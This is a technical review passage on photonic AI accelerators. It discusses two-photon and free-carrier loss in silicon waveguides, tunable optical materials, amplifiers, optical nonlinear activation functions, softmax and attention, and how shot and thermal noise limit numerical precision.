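A brighter laser can make up for loss only to a point. Silicon is transparent at the usual wavelength of 1.55 micrometres because one photon has too little energy to free an electron. At high power, however, many electrons gain enough energy by absorbing two photons at once, a process called two-photon absorption. The freed electrons and the gaps they leave behind, together called free carriers, absorb still more light.

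*Boundary-dominated optomechanics in silicon metamaterial membranes* (2026) models the power P at a distance z along a waveguide as

dP/dz = −αP − βP² − γP³

where α stands for ordinary absorption and scattering, β for two-photon absorption, and γ for absorption by the free carriers it creates. The fraction of light lost per unit of length is therefore α + βP + γP². Doubling the power doubles the fraction lost to two-photon absorption and quadruples the fraction lost to free carriers.

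The power limit for a typical silicon waveguide is around 100 milliwatts. *Control of coherent information via on chip photonic-phononic emitter-receivers* (2014) predicts that total loss reaches 3 dB per centimetre at 110 milliwatts. According to *Compact Brillouin devices through hybrid integration on Silicon* (2017), the output can stop rising above 100 milliwatts in as little as 1.5 centimetres of waveguide. Shorter waveguides tolerate more power, and the devices in that paper, with only 2 millimetres of silicon, showed negligible nonlinear loss. *Hydex Glass* (2015) shows that two-photon absorption caps the output intensity at a value that depends on the material and the length, however bright the input, so changing the waveguide's shape doesn't remove the problem.

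Free carriers also last long enough to affect later inputs. *Boundary-dominated optomechanics in silicon metamaterial membranes* assumes a lifetime of 2.2 nanoseconds, during which 22 inputs would pass at a rate of 10 billion inputs per second. A bright input could therefore dim the ones that follow.

The standard model may be wrong about short pulses, though. Zayets and colleagues sent 13-picosecond pulses through silicon and separately measured the photons lost, the electrons excited and the carriers left behind. Most of the excited electrons fell back within 13 picoseconds, leaving fewer lasting carriers than the model predicts. But the pulses lost more than twice as much light as the measured two-photon transitions could explain, and the cause of the extra loss is still unclear.

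Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimate that, because of noise, the detectors need a signal of about 22 microwatts at a billion samples a second, or 83 microwatts at 10 billion. A path that starts at 100 milliwatts, the rough ceiling, can therefore lose at most 36.6 dB at the lower rate or 30.8 dB at the higher one. The loss in a two-mesh design exceeds both limits at 64 inputs. This calculation is approximate because many inputs contribute to each output.

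The laser is also a limit. Silicon emits light very poorly, so manufacturers make lasers from other semiconductors, usually indium phosphide. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues report up to 250 milliwatts at about 35% efficiency on pure indium phosphide chips, but only 40 milliwatts at about 9% for lasers bonded to silicon. At 9% efficiency, 100 milliwatts of light takes 1.1 watts of electricity, so 64 inputs at 100 milliwatts each would take 71 watts. Most of that electricity becomes heat, which shifts the refractive index of nearby waveguides and disturbs the weights. Al-Qadasi and colleagues warn that the trenches that make heaters efficient worsen the problem because they also trap the heat from absorbed light.

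### Why changing the index tends to bring absorption

*Energy and Power requirements for alteration of the refractive index* (2023) describes the ideal material for adjustable optics as one whose refractive index changes quickly and by a large amount, with little power and little absorption. This combination is hard to achieve because the Kramers–Kronig relations link the refractive index at each wavelength to the absorption at all wavelengths. The relations follow from the fact that a material cannot respond to light before the light arrives.

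*Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications* (2016) explains that a change in absorption at any wavelength generally changes the refractive index at all the others. The index changes a lot near the wavelength where absorption changes most, but the material usually absorbs too much light there to be useful. Designers therefore work at wavelengths farther away, where both effects are weaker.

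Designers can reduce loss in a phase shifter by using light further from the material's absorption line and making the device longer. In a material with a single absorption line, light ten times as far from the line in frequency undergoes about a tenth of the index change and a hundredth of the absorption per unit length. The phase shifter must then be ten times as long to delay the light by the same amount, so its total absorption falls to about a tenth. At a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, a half-cycle delay requires an index change of 0.00775 over 100 micrometres, or 0.000775 over a millimetre.

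*Active Material, Optical Mode and Cavity Impact on electro-optic Modulation Performance* (2016) concludes that no ideal material could change only its refractive index or only its absorption. This is true across the whole spectrum, but at a single wavelength the index can change with almost no added absorption, because the absorption may change at other wavelengths. The conclusion is therefore consistent with Dushaq and colleagues, who describe shifting the phase in a microring without adding optical loss.

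### Four materials compared

Zayets and colleagues measured a loss of 1.15 dB per centimetre in a plain silicon waveguide. At that rate, the half-metre path through the 256-input array in the previous section would lose about 56 dB in the waveguide alone. Silicon doped to change its index with free carriers loses nearly nine times as much, about 1 dB per millimetre according to Al-Qadasi and colleagues, because the carriers also absorb light.

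Silicon nitride's advantage is at high power. Freeing an electron in it takes about 4 electronvolts, and two photons at 1.55 micrometres supply only 1.6, so Zayets and colleagues describe two-photon absorption in it as energetically forbidden. For adjustable weights, Dushaq and colleagues expect designers to guide the light in silicon or silicon nitride and place a different, tunable material on top.

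Dushaq and colleagues credit lithium niobate with "ultra-low propagation loss", but it has to be bonded to a silicon chip. A component made from a transparent material is also not necessarily low-loss. Giamougiannis and colleagues say that emerging electro-optic phase shifters, which use an electric field to change the refractive index, typically have a loss of more than 1 dB each.

Phase-change materials offer large index changes. *Fundamental limits in photonics and electromagnetics* (2026) argues that changing an index by half or more always takes energy comparable to that of the bonds between atoms, and phase-change materials do rearrange those bonds. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues use a loss of 0.3 dB for a splitter with phase-change phase shifters, against 0.23 dB for one with heaters. The difference of 0.07 dB adds up to 18 dB over the 257 splitters of a 256-input mesh, so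 the phase-change version needs 63 times the laser power.

Phase-change cells in crossbars need a large difference between their clearest and darkest states. In the cell that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues consider, the fraction of light transmitted changes by only 0.26, mostly because even the clearest state absorbs much of the light. A silicon attenuator provides a change of 0.83 but draws 25 milliwatts.

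### Whether light computes without dissipation

Huang and colleagues' statement that optical multiplication "does not consume any energy" is correct for an ideal interferometer, which only redistributes light between its outputs. But multiplying by a weight usually discards light. An absorbing cell with a weight of 0.25 turns three quarters of the light entering it into heat. In the two-neuron example from the first section, the attenuator for the smaller stretching factor scales the amplitude by 0.71, which removes about half the power. The detectors then absorb the rest, so the next layer needs new light.

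Huang and colleagues list laser inefficiency, waveguide loss and holding weights as sources of energy consumption to minimize in the whole system. The laser also consumes power while the array waits for data. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* points out that an array in use half the time therefore takes about twice as much energy per inference as one in constant use.

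Light has an advantage in carrying signals over a distance. Shastri and colleagues note that waveguides weaken signals less than metal wires do and produce less heat, provided the laser is off the chip. Moving the laser off the chip makes the chip easier to cool, but the laser still turns most of its electricity into heat.

### Optical amplifiers

Amplifying the light along the way can compensate for loss. A semiconductor optical amplifier does this with an electric current, much like a laser without the mirrors. Al-Qadasi and colleagues note that amplifiers could strengthen the inputs or provide weights greater than 1, but they would need calibration because their gain does not rise in proportion to the current.

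Amplifiers add noise because they emit some light at random and amplify it along with the signal. Even an ideal amplifier with high gain halves the signal-to-noise ratio of a signal whose only noise is shot noise. An amplifier placed before the mesh is limited by how much power silicon can carry, while one placed after it receives a signal that is already weak. Spreading amplifiers through the mesh is a compromise, but each one adds noise that the later ones amplify.

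Offsetting 51.2 dB of loss in a single 256-input mesh would take 768 amplifiers, arranged in three columns with one amplifier per waveguide. Each column would have to supply about 17 dB. If each amplifier drew 100 milliwatts (an assumption for illustration), together they would use 77 watts. Changing an amplifier's gain also changes its refractive index, as the Kramers–Kronig relations require. In coherent designs, this shifts a phase that the computation depends on.

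Al-Qadasi and colleagues conclude that an amplifier always makes the system less energy-efficient. This is plausible for the small arrays and modest lasers they study, but their equation doesn't quite support "always". It divides the laser's energy by the amplifier's gain and adds the amplifier's own consumption, so an amplifier would save energy in a system where the laser used most of the power.

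*Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* instead proposes keeping each optical unit at 4 × 4 and regenerating the signal at its boundary, so loss does not build up from one unit to the next. But if regeneration means converting the light to an electronic signal and back, small units perform fewer operations per conversion. With weights already loaded, a 4 × 4 unit performs 16 MACs for 8 conversions, or 2 per conversion, while a 64 × 64 array performs 32.

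## Nonlinearity

The optics described so far are linear, so doubling the amplitude of every input doubles the amplitude of every output. Activation functions are nonlinear, and light is much less suited to computing them than to computing matrix products. Most photonic accelerators therefore convert the light back into an electronic signal after every layer.

### Why linear layers collapse

The first section noted that linear layers collapse into one, and this remains true when they have offsets. Without activation functions, two layers in a row compute

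h = W₁x + b₁, then y = W₂h + b₂

where x is the list of inputs, W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices, and b₁ and b₂ are the offsets. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

y = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The result is again one matrix and one offset, and repeating the substitution reduces any number of layers to one.

Fischer and colleagues give the exclusive-or function (XOR) as an example of what such a network cannot represent. XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Any linear layer f, with or without an offset, satisfies f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(0,0). For XOR the right-hand side is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, but f(1,1) must be 0, so no choice of weights can produce XOR.

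Linear networks can still do fairly well on easy tasks. *Reprogrammable Electro-Optic Nonlinear Activation Functions for Optical Neural Networks* (Williamson, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) reports that a simulated optical network recognized handwritten digits with 85% accuracy without activation functions and 94% with them. The gap is much larger on harder tasks. *High-capacity computing with self-rectification nonlinear optical neural processor* (Ma, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a plain optical network sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with 1.9% accuracy, while the paper's system with optical activations reached 82.4%. Some of that gain must come from the rest of the system, which also computed attention electronically.

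### Nonlinear materials and nonlinear functions

A neural network's output must be a nonlinear function of the data. This does not strictly require a nonlinear material, which responds differently to bright and dim light. Linear optics can also provide the nonlinearity if the data is encoded in the light or read out from it in the right way.

A photodetector is the simplest example, because it responds to the square of the amplitude. Suppose two beams have amplitudes x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. If one beam is delayed by half a cycle and a beam splitter then combines the two, the power at one output is (x₁ − x₂)²/2. That is 0 when the inputs are equal and ½ when they differ, so the detector computes XOR, up to a scale factor, with no nonlinear material in the light's path.

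Modulators can also provide nonlinearity. *Nonlinear photonic dynamical systems for unconventional computing* (Brunner, Larger and Soriano, 2021) describes a system whose only nonlinearity is that the intensity of light leaving an interferometer varies as the squared sine of the applied voltage. The system recognized spoken digits at a million words per second.

Papers sometimes attribute nonlinearity to a linear optical process. For example, *An all-optical convolutional neural network for image identification* (2025) credits its network's accuracy partly to "the weak nonlinearity inherent in optical diffraction". Diffraction is linear in the light's amplitude, so the nonlinearity more likely comes from detecting the light or from how the system encodes images.

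*Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* expects practical systems to use optics for the linear operations and detection for the nonlinear one for the foreseeable future, even though detection absorbs the light. Keeping the signal optical between layers usually requires a nonlinear material.

### The Kerr effect in silicon

In the Kerr effect, light raises a material's refractive index by Δn = n₂I, where I is the light's intensity and n₂ is a constant that depends on the material. A bright signal therefore travels slightly more slowly than a dim one. The effect is almost instantaneous and occurs in ordinary silicon waveguides, but it is very weak.

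Suppose 10 milliwatts travel through a waveguide with a cross-section of 0.1 square micrometres. The intensity is 0.01 W ÷ 10⁻¹³ m² = 10¹¹ W/m². If n₂ is 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ m²/W, the index rises by 5 × 10⁻⁷. To fall behind by half a cycle, the light has to travel

L = λ/(2Δn) = (1.55 × 10⁻⁶ m) ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 1.55 m

Lengthening the waveguide cannot produce a half-cycle delay without more power, because loss soon leaves the light too weak to have an effect. At 2 dB per centimetre, a waveguide of any length produces at most the nonlinear delay of 2.2 cm of lossless waveguide. That delay is about 1/70 of a half cycle, enough to change an interferometer's transmission by about 2 percentage points. Reaching the half cycle would take about 0.7 watts, well above the level at which two-photon absorption becomes a problem.

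The design also fails under different assumptions. At the loss Zayets and colleagues measured, 1.15 dB per centimetre, the useful length is 3.8 cm, still only about a fortieth of the length required. Khurgin (2022), in *Nonlinear Optics*, uses a lower n₂ of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m²/W, which increases the required length to 2.3 metres.

### Interaction time

Khurgin attributes this weakness to the fact that photons carry no charge and affect one another only through a material's electrons. Changing the refractive index means disturbing those electrons or the bonds that hold them, which takes a similar energy density whatever the method. In the materials he compares, changing the index by 100% would take between 12,000 and 181,000 joules per cubic centimetre, whether by heat, electric fields, sound waves or intense light. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but they make a material thousands of times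 better unlikely.

The power needed can vary far more than the energy, because the material can collect the energy over a longer period. Khurgin calls this period the interaction time. He estimates that the intensity needed for a quarter-cycle delay, multiplied by the interaction time, is always about 10 to 1,000 gigawatt-picoseconds per square centimetre. At the silicon example's intensity of 0.01 gigawatts per square centimetre, the interaction time would have to be 1 to 100 nanoseconds. The example fits this estimate, because a quarter-cycle delay takes 0.78 metres of waveguide, which light crosses in about 9 nanoseconds.

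In a "fast" nonlinearity such as the Kerr effect, the interaction time is the time light spends in the material. A longer path delays each result but does not reduce the number of inputs per second, and in principle the light can be reused. In a "slow" nonlinearity, the material absorbs light, which excites electrons or heats the material. The change lasts until the material recovers, which can take from tens of femtoseconds to milliseconds. Slow nonlinearities need only a few micrometres of material, but the recovery time limits the input rate and the absorbed light becomes heat. Khurgin notes that experiments with switching in under a picosecond typically use fewer than 100 million pulses a second, so they handle at most 100 megabits a second.

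He is also sceptical of reports of "giant" nonlinearities in materials a few atoms thick. Dividing a tiny effect by a tiny thickness gives a large coefficient, but the total delay is still tiny.

### Resonators and bandwidth

A ring resonator increases the interaction time without a long waveguide. At the resonant wavelength, light goes round the ring many times before it leaks out, and new light adds to the light already there, which raises the intensity. The average time light stays in the ring, called the photon lifetime, is Q/(2πf), where Q is the ring's quality factor and f is the light's frequency, about 193 terahertz at a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres.

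The same lifetime limits the speed. Light from earlier inputs has to leak out before the ring can respond properly to a new one, so the bandwidth is only f/Q.

In a silicon ring with a radius of 10 micrometres, a group index of 4 and the same 10-milliwatt input, Q has to be about 64,000 for the Kerr effect to shift the resonance by its own width. The photon lifetime is then 52 picoseconds and the bandwidth 3 GHz, too little for 10 billion inputs a second. About 1.25 watts would circulate in the ring, so two-photon absorption would add to the loss. Halving Q would double the bandwidth but require four times the input power. At a bandwidth of 10 GHz, each activation would need about 110 milliwatts of light, or 110 watts for a layer of 1,000 neurons.

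Khurgin reviews many complex structures and concludes that a simple microresonator is still the best practical option. *Color symmetry breaking in a nonlinear optical microcavity* (2026) shows that a microresonator can produce several useful response curves, including some close to standard activation functions. According to the paper, the speed should depend only on how long light takes to build up in the cavity, although heating also contributed to the measured response. Williamson and colleagues point out that in a large network, every resonator would need its own calibration circuit to keep the responses alike.

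### Miller's and Keyes's criteria

Miller (2010), in *Are optical transistors the logical next step?*, lists six criteria that an optical switch must meet for use in a digital computer, crediting the first four to Robert Keyes's 1985 article in *Science*. In Miller's view, nearly all proposals failed most of the criteria. Miller's article is about digital logic, so applying the criteria to an analog neural network requires inference.

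The first criterion is cascadability, meaning that the output of one device has the right form to drive the next. A network that keeps its signal in light through several layers needs this as much as a logic circuit does. In the activation that Ma and colleagues built, a crystal doubles the frequency of bright light and a filter blocks the unconverted light. The output therefore has half the wavelength of the input and cannot drive an identical second stage.

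Fan-out is the ability of one device to drive several others. A logic gate has to drive at least two, but a neuron in a fully connected network has to drive every neuron in the next layer, perhaps thousands. So this criterion is more demanding for a neural network than for logic, unless each layer starts with new light.

A logic gate can restore a slightly degraded signal because only two values are valid. In an analog network every intermediate value is valid, so a device cannot separate a small error from the data. Analog networks therefore have to tolerate the errors that build up from layer to layer.

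The last of Keyes's four requirements is isolation between input and output, which prevents reflected light from acting as a new input. This requirement applies to any network in which signals should move only forwards, but some scattering designs deliberately let light travel back and forth.

Miller's fifth criterion is that a device should not need a very precise operating point. Rings and interferometers do badly on this criterion. A neural network can tolerate fixed errors better than a logic circuit, because calibration or training can compensate for them, but drift remains a problem.

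The sixth is that loss should not change the value a signal represents. In digital logic, loss matters only if it drops a 1 below the threshold. In an analog network, the optical power represents the number, so a loss of 1 dB turns 0.8 into 0.64. The system can correct for a known, constant loss by adjusting its weights.

Miller also sets an energy target, which is much easier for a neural network to meet. Logic operations in silicon already took about a femtojoule each in 2010, and he expected future ones to take tens of attojoules, the energy of a few hundred photons. But a neural network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs performs 1,000 MACs for every activation, so an activation that uses 10 picojoules adds only 10 femtojoules to each MAC.

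Miller favours detectors and modulators integrated closely with transistors, because such hybrids may meet all six criteria. He thought only one device had met them well enough for large logic systems, and it was a hybrid of this kind.

### Activations that keep the signal in light

A saturable absorber blocks most dim light but lets bright light through, because bright light excites so many of its electrons that few remain to absorb more. Williamson and colleagues cite thresholds of 1 to 10 milliwatts for absorbers made from two-dimensional materials. At 10 billion inputs a second, those thresholds equal only 0.1 to 1 picojoule of light per activation. Saturable absorbers are harder to use in deep networks because the light weakens at each layer. If each layer loses 10 dB, light that starts at 10 milliwatts falls to 1 milliwatt after one layer and 0.1 milliwatts after two, and at that power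 the absorber's response is almost linear. Fabrication also usually fixes the shape of the response, so the hardware cannot switch to a different activation function.

Other materials have the same problem with depth. *Engineering nonlinear activation functions for all-optical neural networks via quantum interference* (2025) discusses activations in which a strong input beam makes a cloud of atoms transparent to a weak output beam, so the power falls at every layer. The paper proposes using beams of similar strength instead, and supports this with numerical results.

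In *All-Optical Nonlinear Activation Function for Photonic Neural Networks*, Miscuglio, Mehrabian and colleagues (2018) simulated a film containing carbon-60 molecules, which absorbs a larger share of light as it gets brighter. A network with this activation recognized nearly all the handwritten digits, but the simulation ignored noise. The film is also a slow nonlinearity in Khurgin's sense. Its excited states last up to 280 microseconds in the model, so at 10 billion inputs a second it would still be responding to earlier inputs when a new one arrived.

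Ma and colleagues tested their frequency-doubling crystal in a network that recognized 98% of handwritten digits, compared with about 80% without the crystal. They report 590,000 tasks a second and 11,000 tasks per joule, which implies a system power of about 54 watts. They compare the crystal's response to a threshold, but frequency-doubled light usually grows with the square of the input power, so the transition is gradual.

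### Activations that use electronics

Williamson and colleagues propose an activation function that converts only 10% of the light to an electrical signal. This signal is amplified and sets the voltage on an interferometer, which the other 90% of the light passes through. A brighter input changes the interferometer's transmission more. Adjusting a bias voltage changes the shape of the function, and a stronger amplifier lets it work with weaker light.

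They assume that each activation draws 100 milliwatts, runs at 10 GHz and adds about 120 picoseconds of delay. That is 10 picojoules per activation, or 100 femtojoules per MAC for an array with 100 inputs, not counting the power to hold the weights. A complete digital MAC takes about 46 femtojoules, according to Tsakyridis and colleagues, so the array would need more than about 217 inputs before the activation alone used less energy per MAC than digital arithmetic.

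A laser neuron produces new light instead. Nahmias, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *A Laser Spiking Neuron in a Photonic Integrated Circuit*, built one in which two detectors drive a small laser that fires a pulse when the weighted inputs are strong enough. With an amplifier, the output was stronger than the input, and the output pulses had nearly the same length even when the input pulses varied in length. The neuron therefore meets Miller's criteria for fan-out and restoration better than a passive material does, but it can only output a pulse or no pulse, not a continuous value.

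The neuron drew 0.26 watts, almost all of it in the amplifier. Nahmias and colleagues convert this to 260 femtojoules per MAC by assuming about 200 input wavelengths and a decision every 200 picoseconds. Their experiment with several wavelengths used eight, which would give 6.5 picojoules per MAC at the same power and speed.

The most flexible option is to digitize the result and compute the activation electronically, because a digital circuit can apply any function. Each layer also starts with new light at full strength. Nearly all the overhead comes from converting the signals to digital form and back, which also adds delay to every layer.

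Judging from how the arrays work, large layers often require this option anyway. When the system splits a layer into tiles, it has to add up the partial results before it applies the activation. For example, if two partial results are 0.5 and −0.6, their sum is −0.1, which the common activation function from the first section turns into 0. Applying the function to each part first would wrongly give 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. A layer with 4,096 inputs on a 64-input array produces 64 partial results for each output, so an optical activation at the array's exit would act before they are added up. Detectors that accumulate charge across all the partial results avoid this problem, but they also convert the optical signal to an electrical one.

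### Nonlinearity from linear scattering

Another approach is to encode the data in the optical components instead of in the light. If light passes through two plates that each transmit a fraction x of its amplitude, the output amplitude is proportional to x². The output is a nonlinear function of x, even though neither plate is a nonlinear material, because each plate multiplies the amplitude by x. *Exploiting structural nonlinearity of a reconfigurable multiple-scattering system* (2022) introduces the term "structural nonlinearity" for this effect.

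Yildirim, Dinc and colleagues (2023), in *Nonlinear Processing with Linear Optics*, built such a system from a liquid-crystal panel facing a mirror. The light bounces between them and meets up to four patterns on the panel, each containing a scaled and shifted copy of the same image. For one pixel and two patterns, the light is multiplied by

(s₁x + b₁)(s₂x + b₂) = s₁s₂x² + (s₁b₂ + s₂b₁)x + b₁b₂

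where training sets the values of s and b. With N patterns, the output contains powers of the data up to xᴺ, as well as products of different pixels. A camera records the result, and a digital linear classifier makes the final decision.

Repeating the image in every pattern gave higher accuracy than showing it once, with the same number of patterns and pixels. The benefit was larger for photographs than for handwritten digits, for which the camera's squaring of the amplitude provided nearly enough nonlinearity. Each reflection from the panel kept 69% of the light, so 23% remained after four reflections and about 2% would remain after ten. This loss limits how complex a function the system can compute. The data also enters through the liquid-crystal panel, which is far slower than a fast modulator.

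Wanjura and Marquardt (2023), in *Fully Non-Linear Neuromorphic Computing with Linear Wave Scattering*, propose a chip that could take inputs faster. The data sets the resonant frequencies of coupled rings, and light scatters back and forth among them. If each round trip multiplies the amplitude by rx, where x is the input and r is a constant, the contributions add up to

1 + rx + (rx)² + (rx)³ + … = 1/(1 − rx)

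An input x that enters in one place gives an output of the form (ax + b)/(cx + d), and entering it in more places allows more complicated functions. With electro-optic tuning, the rings could respond to new inputs billions of times a second.

In simulation, the design recognized small images of digits with 94.7% accuracy, the same as a conventional network. Each of the 64 pixels entered twice, so the first layer needed 128 resonators. Wanjura and Marquardt recommend using few layers because, with about three or more, loss and light getting trapped in parts of the network may hinder training.

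Some newer designs produce activation functions with even simpler optics. *Breaking the Cascade* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computed nine nonlinear functions at once with a single patterned surface and intensity detection. By contrast, *ReDON* (2026) finds that linear diffractive networks fail to reproduce common activation functions. The results are compatible because *ReDON* tested a minimal network with nine input pixels, only one of which varied, while *Breaking the Cascade* trained the surface to work with the encoded data. *General-Purpose Nonlinear Function Approximation via Linear Integrated Photonics* (2026) achieves similar results on a chip, but still needs electronic processing afterwards and does not show a saving in energy or time.

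The main weakness of structural nonlinearity is that it does not reproduce an ordinary neural network layer. Ma and colleagues object that a system that repeats the data can no longer apply an arbitrary matrix. *Nonlinear Computation with Linear Optics via Source-Position Encoding* (2025) likewise argues that these systems cannot strictly implement most conventional layers, though they can be useful for particular tasks. Yildirim and colleagues accept that their system is a different kind of network but find that it can reach comparable accuracy. An operator therefore could not simply load an existing language model onto such hardware. Someone would have to train a new model for it.

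### Softmax, normalization and attention

Activation functions usually act on one number at a time. Large language models also need operations in which every output depends on many inputs. Softmax turns a list of scores s₁, s₂, … into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the last score lowers the other two results, so no device that receives only one signal can compute softmax. Normalization poses the same problem, since one common version divides each number in a list by the root mean square of the whole list. A detector can easily add up optical power, but dividing every signal by the total is much harder. Miscuglio and colleagues had no optical design for softmax, and Ma and colleagues still use electronics for both operations.

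In attention, the model produces two lists of numbers for each word, a query and a key, and compares words by multiplying queries by keys. Because both depend on the input, doubling the input would quadruple the product (without normalization), so attention is nonlinear even before softmax. The detector pair that Hamerly and colleagues proposed can multiply two changing light signals, but the system first has to convert both the queries and the keys into light.

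Ma and colleagues describe a language model with 117 million parameters that uses optics for the fixed weights and activation functions, and electronics for the query–key products, softmax and normalization. They put the optical share of the arithmetic at 81.8% to 99.5%. If resource use were proportional to arithmetic and the optical part used no resources, the model's total use would fall by a factor of 5.5 at the lower share and 200 at the higher one.

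The optical share also depends on the length of the text. In a standard language model layer of width d, producing one token takes about 12d² MACs with fixed weights and 2dn MACs for attention to n earlier tokens. For a width of 4,096, attention accounts for about 14% of these MACs after 4,096 tokens and about 80% after 100,000.

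## Noise and numerical precision

A photonic accelerator obtains its results by measuring light, and these measurements contain errors. An optical multiplier therefore gives a slightly different value each time it receives the same inputs, while a digital one always gives the same result. The size of these errors determines which neural networks the hardware can run and how much light it needs.

### Effective bits

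Engineers express the accuracy of an analog result in effective bits, the number of bits in a digital result of the same accuracy. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication*, scale the possible answers to run from 0 to 1 and calculate

b = −log₂(RMS error)

where the RMS error is the root-mean-square difference between the measured and correct answers. An error of 6% gives about 4 bits, and 0.2% gives about 9. Each additional bit halves the error.

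Tsakyridis and colleagues use a stricter formula, b = log₂(range ÷ (√12 × noise) + 1), where the noise is a standard deviation. The √12 appears because rounding to the nearest step causes an RMS error of the step size divided by √12. By this formula, an error of 0.2% gives only 7.2 bits, so two papers can report precisions almost 2 bits apart for identical hardware.

Papers also report precision for different quantities. *GHz spiking neuromorphic photonic chip with in-situ training* (2025) reports more than 8 bits for how accurately the chip sets its weights. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* reports 8.2 bits for single products and 9.87 bits for sums of 256 products. The 9.87-bit figure compares the error with the largest sum that the weights allow. If weights and inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a typical sum of 256 products is about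 4% of that maximum, so the same error gives about 5 bits of precision relative to a typical sum.

### Random noise and systematic error

Random noise changes from one run to the next. Shot noise occurs because light arrives as individual photons, thermal noise because electrons in the detector's circuits move at random, and laser noise because the laser's brightness fluctuates. Doubling the light halves the relative error from thermal noise and cuts the relative error from shot noise by about 30%, but it doesn't change the relative error from a laser that fluctuates by a fixed percentage.

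Averaging several runs also reduces random noise, but the error falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so each additional bit of precision requires four times as many runs.

Systematic errors repeat from run to run, so averaging does not reduce them. They come from fabrication variation, which makes every component slightly different, and from crosstalk, in which light or heat from one component affects another. Calibration can correct these errors, but thermal drift slowly changes them, so a calibration eventually goes out of date.

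Higher-resolution converters do not necessarily make photonic multiplication more accurate. In *LightMat-HP*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) multiplied numbers with two modulators in a row, using 14-bit converters at the input and 12-bit converters at the output, but found the multiplication accurate only for numbers of up to 5 bits. The average relative error was 7.8% for 3-bit numbers and 16% for 7-bit numbers, mostly because of noise, drift and the modulators' imperfect response.

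### How many photons a result needs

Photons reach a detector at random times. If a signal contains n photons on average, the count varies with a standard deviation of √n, so the relative error is √n ÷ n, or 1/√n. A result with b effective bits needs a relative error of 2⁻ᵇ at full strength. Therefore

1/√n = 2⁻ᵇ, which gives n = 2²ᵇ

Eight bits of precision require 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, photons. At a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, each photon carries 1.28 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the total is about 8 femtojoules, and each additional bit quadruples that energy.

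| Effective bits | Photons per output | Light energy per output | Per product, 1,000 products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 33 aJ | 0.03 aJ |
| 8 | 65,536 | 8.4 fJ | 8.4 aJ |
| 12 | 16.8 million | 2.2 pJ | 2.2 fJ |
| 16 | 4.3 billion | 550 pJ | 550 fJ |

The last column is much lower because all the products that make up an output share one detector reading. This saving requires the system to give up some precision in the sum. Tsakyridis and colleagues point out that the exact sum of N numbers of k bits each has k + log₂N bits. Adding 1,024 numbers of 8 bits each gives 18 bits, and a detector would need about 69 billion photons to preserve them all. Photonic accelerators instead keep about as many bits in the output as in the inputs.

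Tsakyridis and colleagues calculate that the light energy per MAC, including laser losses, is 3.85 attojoules × (2ᵇ − 1)² ÷ N. At 8 bits and without sharing (N = 1), that is 250 femtojoules, about 30 times the figure in the table. Their assumption of a 20% efficient laser accounts for a factor of 5, and their stricter definition of a bit accounts for most of the rest.

They also assume that the energy of a digital multiply-accumulate operation grows in proportion to its bits, starting from 46 femtojoules at 8 bits. On these figures, an optical array that sums 1,000 products uses far less energy than digital arithmetic at 8 bits, about the same at 12, and about 180 times as much at 16. The optical estimate includes only the energy of the light and assumes that no light is lost.

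With ordinary receivers, thermal noise matters more than shot noise. Hamerly and colleagues put the noise of a typical amplifier at about 1,000 electrons. If every photon frees one electron, reaching 8 bits against thermal noise alone takes 256,000 photons, four times the shot-noise requirement. The thermal-noise requirement doubles with each additional bit, which is slower than the shot-noise requirement grows, so shot noise becomes the larger constraint above about 10 bits. Tiny detectors with a capacitance of 1 femtofarad could work without an amplifier and would reduce the noise to about 12 electrons, but they must be placed very close to the circuits they drive.

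### Why a sum can be accurate when its products are not

If each product delivers one photon on average, the detector receives no photon 37% of the time, so a single product is almost useless. Summing 100 such products gives an error of 10%. Summing 1,000 gives 1,000 photons, give or take 32, which is an error of about 3%, or 5 bits of precision. The relative error shrinks because the signal grows in proportion to the number of products, while independent random errors partly cancel and grow only with the square root of that number. Wider layers, which sum more products, therefore need fewer photons per product for the same precision.

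Negative numbers reduce this benefit. If the positive products deliver 500 photons and the negative ones 450, the difference is 50, but the random errors of the two counts combine to about 31. Errors that affect all the products alike, such as those from a dimmer laser, do not cancel either.

Layers wider than the array also lose some of the benefit, because they have to be split into tiles and each tile's readout adds amplifier noise. Adding the tiles' results digitally still averages out the shot noise.

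### The standard quantum limit

Hamerly and colleagues use the term standard quantum limit for the lowest light level at which a network still works well despite shot noise. They simulated this noise in each layer of networks trained to recognize handwritten digits and reduced the light until the error rate was about twice the noise-free rate.

A network with hidden layers of 100 neurons needed 5 to 10 photons per MAC, while one with hidden layers of 1,000 neurons needed 0.5 to 1, or 50 to 100 zeptojoules (thousandths of an attojoule). AlexNet, an older image-classification network, needed about 20 photons per MAC. Its first layer was the most sensitive to noise, probably because each output sums only 363 products, compared with more than 2,000 in the other convolutional layers.

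A larger network can even need less total light than a smaller one to reach the same accuracy. Two of the simulated networks had similar accuracy without noise, and one performed eight times as many MACs as the other. The larger one was more accurate at every level of total light energy, because it averaged over more neurons.

*The role of all-optical neural networks* (2023) simulated shot noise in networks that keep signals as light between layers and estimated an energy of hundreds of zeptojoules per operation.

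The limit for wide layers is below the thermodynamic minimum energy for ordinary digital logic, which Hamerly and colleagues put at about 3 attojoules for a 32-bit MAC. This is possible because that minimum applies to operations that erase information, and optical interference is reversible. Squeezed light, which has less noise than laser light, could in principle lower the limit further, but Hamerly and colleagues expect it to increase the total energy because squeezing adds photons.

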